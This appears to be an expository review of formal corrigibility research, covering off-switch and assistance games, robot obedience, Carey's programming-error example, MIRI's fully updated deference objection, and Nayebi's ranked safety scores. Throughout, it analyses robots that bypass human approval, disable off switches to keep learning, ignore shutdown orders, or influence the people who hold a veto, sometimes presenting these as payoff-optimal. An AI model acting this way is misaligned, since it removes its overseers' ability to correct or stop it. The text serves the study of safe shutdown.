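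The robot can do better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The expected payoff is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues find that no other policy does as well. The gain comes entirely from running legacy code on version 1.0, which a person who didn't know the type of code would have blocked for fear of a crash.

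The robot therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human whose interests it shares, even though it knows that the legacy code won't work half the time and that the human could have told it when to expect a failure.

Garber and colleagues also prove that this problem disappears when the human's observations contain everything relevant in the robot's. The robot can then always defer without loss, even if the human doesn't know everything about the situation. The original game is a special case, because the human knows U_a and the robot has no information of its own. If instead the robot's observations contain everything relevant in the human's, the robot never needs to defer.

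Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot defer less often. In a second variant of the game, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| Person's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

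If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot does best by always asking, for an expected payoff of 1. If the person can see the whole number, the robot does best by running type A code without asking and asking only about type B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. The person can now tell version 1.0, where type B does serious damage, from version 1.1, where it helps. That knowledge is most useful if the person also knows the code is type B, and the robot can convey this by asking only about type B code.

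In the opposite case, a robot fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. A novice always benefits from its help, but an expert benefits only when there are many bugs, because the robot sometimes introduces new ones. A robot that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs asks the programmer when there are few or some, and goes ahead when there are many. A less informed robot, which can't tell "some" from "many", goes ahead in both cases. It therefore asks less often, even though the programmer's answer would matter when there are only some bugs.

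In the File Deletion Game, the robot could tell the person which kind of code it has. The person could then approve the code exactly when it works, for an expected payoff of 2, and the robot could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a robot able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without lowering the expected payoff. But if it can communicate only part of what it has observed, allowing it one additional message can change its behavior from always deferring to almost never deferring, even though the best achievable payoff never falls. This matters in practice when a machine has to compress what it knows into a short summary for a person to approve.

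These results assume that the human and robot find the best pair of policies together, which can be very hard to compute. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a person who ignores what the robot's decision to ask implies about its information. Giving this person more information, or the robot less, can still make the robot defer less. Extra information for the person can even lower the payoff, so a robot could have an incentive to keep them less informed.

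Garber and colleagues argue that people may have reason to mind being bypassed even when the robot's policy gives them the highest expected payoff, because the payoff in a model may leave out some of what they care about. If legacy code on version 2.0 did some harm that the payoff table omitted, the robot would run it without giving the person a chance to object. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses the problem by changing what the robot maximises. It proves that a small set of utility functions is enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted single-round version of Garber and colleagues' game.

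## When the robot's uncertainty shrinks or its model of the human is wrong

A robot defers more when it is less sure what the human wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making it as unsure as possible. They imagine a designer who knows from market research how much an action's value varies between customers, and whose robot gets one noisy reading of what its own customer wants. The designer can make the robot more deferential by having it treat the reading as noisier than it is. But this lowers the customer's average payoff, which is highest when the robot is exactly as unsure as its evidence warrants.

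The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, because a veto can stop a bad proposal but can't turn it into a good one. Suppose the robot may propose one hotel room, and one of the available rooms is worth 60 to the person while the others are worth −10. The off switch works, and the person uses it to refuse bad rooms. The robot has evidence that points to the right room 80% of the time. If it trusts the evidence, the expected payoff is 48. If it ignores the evidence and picks at random, the expected payoff is 30 with two rooms to choose from and only 6 with ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. The designer therefore has to get the robot's uncertainty right, which is close to Neth's point about priors.

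### Learning from orders

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. In practice, a robot would learn about people by watching them, so its uncertainty would shrink. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied what happens then in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In each round of their game, the human orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. If the action is booking a hotel room, the features might be the room's price and its distance from the station. The human knows the weights, which the robot has to infer from the orders.

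Milli and colleagues track two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot does what it is told. The autonomy advantage is how much more the human benefits, on average, from the robot's own choice than from having the order carried out. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can improve on the human's orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

The best robot averages the weights it still considers possible, according to their probability, and takes the action that scores highest under that average. Milli and colleagues proved that this robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. A rational human's order is the best action under every set of weights that fits the orders so far, so it is also the best under their average. If the human makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise those mistakes. From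 then on it always takes the best action, so it obeys only as often as the human's orders are optimal. If a person picks the best room on seven trips out of ten, a robot that has learned their tastes will book the room they ask for on about seven trips and a better one on the other three.

A more error-prone human makes the eventual advantage larger, but the advantage takes longer to appear because that human's orders are worse evidence about the weights.

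### When the robot's model leaves something out

These results assume that the robot considers the right features. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions, ten relevant features and a noisily rational human with β = 2, and varied the number of features in the robot's model. A robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have, and could leave the human worse off than a robot that simply followed orders. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the correct features, but still reached the maximum advantage as it learned from the orders that the extra features didn't matter. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of a more complex model.

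A robot can disobey because its model leaves out a feature the person cares about. Suppose a robot knows about price and distance but not about noise. It can book a room that is good on both, middling on both or poor on both, with equal steps between them. The person orders the middling room because it is the only quiet one. No matter how the robot weighs price and distance, one of the other two rooms scores at least as well, so it attributes the order to human error and books a different room.

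Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that a robot in this position can end up "confidently wrong". Filan asked whether it could learn to tell a person's irrationality from a gap in its own model. Hadfield-Menell replied that in some cases it couldn't, however much it observed. A pattern of brain activity that predicts what someone does next might be the anticipation of ice cream, or it might trigger a tic that the person would rather not have. Behaviour alone doesn't show which it is, so the designers have to assume something about what counts as a preference.

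The robot may also misjudge β, which measures how error-prone the human is. A maximum-likelihood learner, though cruder, is less affected by this mistake. It has no prior belief about the weights and picks those that make the observed orders most probable. If the human is noisily rational, that probability depends only on the weights divided by β, so a robot that sets β at twice its true value also doubles its estimate of every weight. This leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, so the robot acts just as it would with the right β.

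The best robot lacks this protection because it starts with a prior belief about how large the weights are. If it overestimates β, it weighs that prior too heavily against the orders. The maximum-likelihood learner's protection covers only the ranking of actions. To decide whether a question is worth a fixed amount of the person's time, the robot would need to know the actual size of the weights, which requires the right β.

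A maximum-likelihood learner also follows the human's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues used this fact to build a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders. It also fits weights to each order separately, as if it were the first, and checks whether those weights recommend the ordered action. They nearly always should if the list of features is complete. If they fail noticeably often, the robot concludes that features are missing and always obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement. In the simulations, this robot did better than an ordinary maximum-likelihood learner when features were missing and just as well when none were.

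Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, pointed out that a robot can pass this test and still have a badly wrong model. Suppose a hotel has quiet back rooms and noisy front rooms, but the robot's model treats them as the same. The person orders a back room ten times, and each time the robot correctly predicts that they will choose this hotel. After the trial period, the robot starts booking on its own and always gets a front room. In Carey's version, the model merges a better action with a worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the robot can score perfectly in the trial and then ignore shutdown orders permanently.

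Hadfield-Menell advised Filan to let the decision depend on how well the designers think they have identified the relevant features. Designers of a self-driving car may have done this well, in which case the car can weigh an order against its own estimate. When designers are much less sure, the robot should generally defer, at least for a long initial period. The advice is sensible, but it relies on the designers' confidence being justified, and in Carey's example the trial would have given them false confidence.

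### A robot that has finished learning

Even a robot with a good model of the human has less reason to ask as it learns more, and no reason once it knows everything it could learn from the human's answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference and consider it a serious objection to relying on uncertainty for safety.

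In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explains the objection with a machine that has three equally likely theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The machine starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against the first theory. The machine could now guess between the other two or make some of each. It might do better still to let itself be switched off, as in the off-switch game, since people would then pursue whatever they really want. MIRI replies that the machine could also refuse to shut down, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory, which it would score above every other option.

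The Off-Switch Game lists the limitation behind this objection, which is that the switch is the robot's only source of information. In the hotel case, suppose the unsure robot, whose range is −40 to +60, faces a person who gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Deferring is worth 0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7 and booking at once is worth 10, so the robot defers. But suppose it could disable the switch, read the person's old travel diaries and learn exactly what the room is worth to them. It would then book only if the room was welcome, for an expected payoff of 18, so it disables the switch. The same is true at any error rate above zero, as long as reading the diaries doesn't reduce the payoff and reveals exactly what the room is worth to the person.

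In this example the person is better off with the switch disabled, and the main defence of the approach builds on cases like it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the robot would not need an off switch if the designers had set up the inference correctly and the robot had truly resolved its uncertainty. He added that people's preferences may drift, in which case the robot would never finish learning them.

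The objection is much stronger if the robot has learned the wrong thing. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Gleave imagines a robot that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the robot may conclude that they are biased against admitting to such a plain taste, and bring vanilla anyway.

Alexander published replies from both Russell and Yudkowsky, and identified their main disagreement as whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing could correct. Russell thought MIRI's example could arise only if the designers had given zero probability to everything except paperclips in three colours. He argued that if the prior left out people's true preferences but included a substitute close enough to give them 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than on their own. He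 also argued that continuing to observe people is itself an action, so the robot would have a reason to ask permission for that too, unless observing them was guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops learning when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. Yudkowsky expects this average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can now state, and thinks a capable machine would foresee this and protect itself in advance. A machine with a perfect learning rule still wouldn't let anyone stop it, although nobody would need to.

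Russell's point about asking permission holds only while the robot still expects to learn something from the answer. His point about a close substitute is true because he defines closeness by how well people would do, but it leaves open how designers could tell that their prior contained such a substitute. Milli and colleagues' simulations partly support Yudkowsky, since they show that a learner with missing features can settle on a wrong answer and do worse than if it had obeyed blindly, but they don't show that the result would be catastrophic.

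Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, questions whether learning human preferences correctly would be enough. A machine with a settled and correct goal of protecting human welfare would have no reason to harm people, but it could still have a reason to make a veto less likely, for instance by influencing the few people who hold it. Clark's argument applies to a machine that also trusts its own competence, since one that knew what people wanted but doubted its ability to achieve it would still have a reason to value oversight.

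In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell concluded from results like these that it is "probably a mistake" to build systems that become fully rational agents in the limit. Hadfield-Menell also said that simply designing today's systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Current inference methods can't track the kinds of uncertainty that systems powerful enough to pose that risk would need.

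### A programming error

A robot can also ignore an order to stop if it is uncertain about the wrong thing. Carey shows this with a numerical example, which can be retold as a hotel story. The person is equally likely to be allergic to cats or not, and the robot doesn't know which. An ordinary room is worth 1. A cheaper room in a hotel with a resident cat is worth 2 to someone without the allergy and −50 to someone with it. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the robot scores the cheaper room as +54 for someone with the allergy.

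The faulty robot books the room with the cat whatever the person tells it. It doesn't know whether that room is worth 2 or 54, but both are more than 1, so no answer can change its choice. If the person then orders it to shut down, which is worth 0, it carries on for the same reason. The table compares this robot with one that Carey hard-codes to stop on command.

| Person and robot | Chance | Robot judges whether to stop | Hard-coded stop |
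|---|---|---|---|
| Not allergic, correct robot | 45% | 2 | 1 |
| Not allergic, faulty robot | 5% | 2 | 0 |
| Allergic, correct robot | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| Allergic, faulty robot | 5% | −50 | 0 |
| Expected result | | −1.05 | 0.9 |

The third column assumes that the person gives the best possible orders, and the expected result is still negative, at 1 + 0.45 − 2.5 = −1.05. In the last column, the person always asks for the ordinary room and orders a stop if the robot goes for the other one. Someone who asked for the cheaper room when they had no allergy could raise the expected result from 0.9 to 1.45. However, the hard-coded stop fails if the robot can avoid the state where it applies. Carey also considered extra rewards for stopping, including a form of utility indifference, but found no satisfactory fix among them.

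The example is consistent with the theorems of Hadfield-Menell et al. and Milli et al., because both assume that the robot's beliefs are correct given its evidence. Carey objects to relying on that assumption. People want a shutdown button for when every other safeguard has failed, and an error in the prior or the reward function is one of the most likely reasons they would need it. Avoiding all such errors would require a robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

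Carey therefore argues that shutdown should rest on weaker assumptions. The designers would write a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system, and ideally they would rigorously verify its code. Even if the prior or the reward function is wrong, the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described within the CIRL framework but does not construct one.

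In the same comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Gleave replies that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that as far as Gleave knows, the creators of CIRL never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's conditions. That is fair to them, but it doesn't reduce the need for a backup that survives the most likely mistakes.

### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, attempts something closer to what Carey asked for. The robot has five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward it for

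1. waiting for the human's approval,
2. keeping the off switch within reach,
3. telling the truth,
4. avoiding irreversible effects, and
5. doing its task.

The robot maximises a weighted sum of the five scores. The designer caps the task score and sets the weights so that no gain on the lower-ranked scores can make up for acting without approval.

The hotel robot that was 90% sure of its room would now ask no matter how often the person made mistakes, because asking is worth more to it than any booking. It would also ask despite Carey's programming error, as long as the limit on the task score allowed for the mistaken 54. An error in the score for waiting would be more serious. Nayebi proves that if the robot has to learn the scores, its chance of breaking one of the safety rules in a single round is at most proportional to the size of the errors. Small errors therefore add little risk,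 but a reversed sign in the top score would be a large error.

This robot asks for approval even when the answer is obvious, so it has the same drawback as Freedman and Gleave's household robot. A good outcome also depends on the human. Nayebi proves that a robot can be corrigible and still make people worse off on average. To rule that out, Nayebi has to assume that the human stops every action that looks worse than shutdown given what they know.

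Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, provided each safety margin exceeds 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is an upper limit on the total score in one round and γ is how much the robot values the next round relative to the present one. The smallest margin is less than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while M is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which excludes any robot that plans far ahead.
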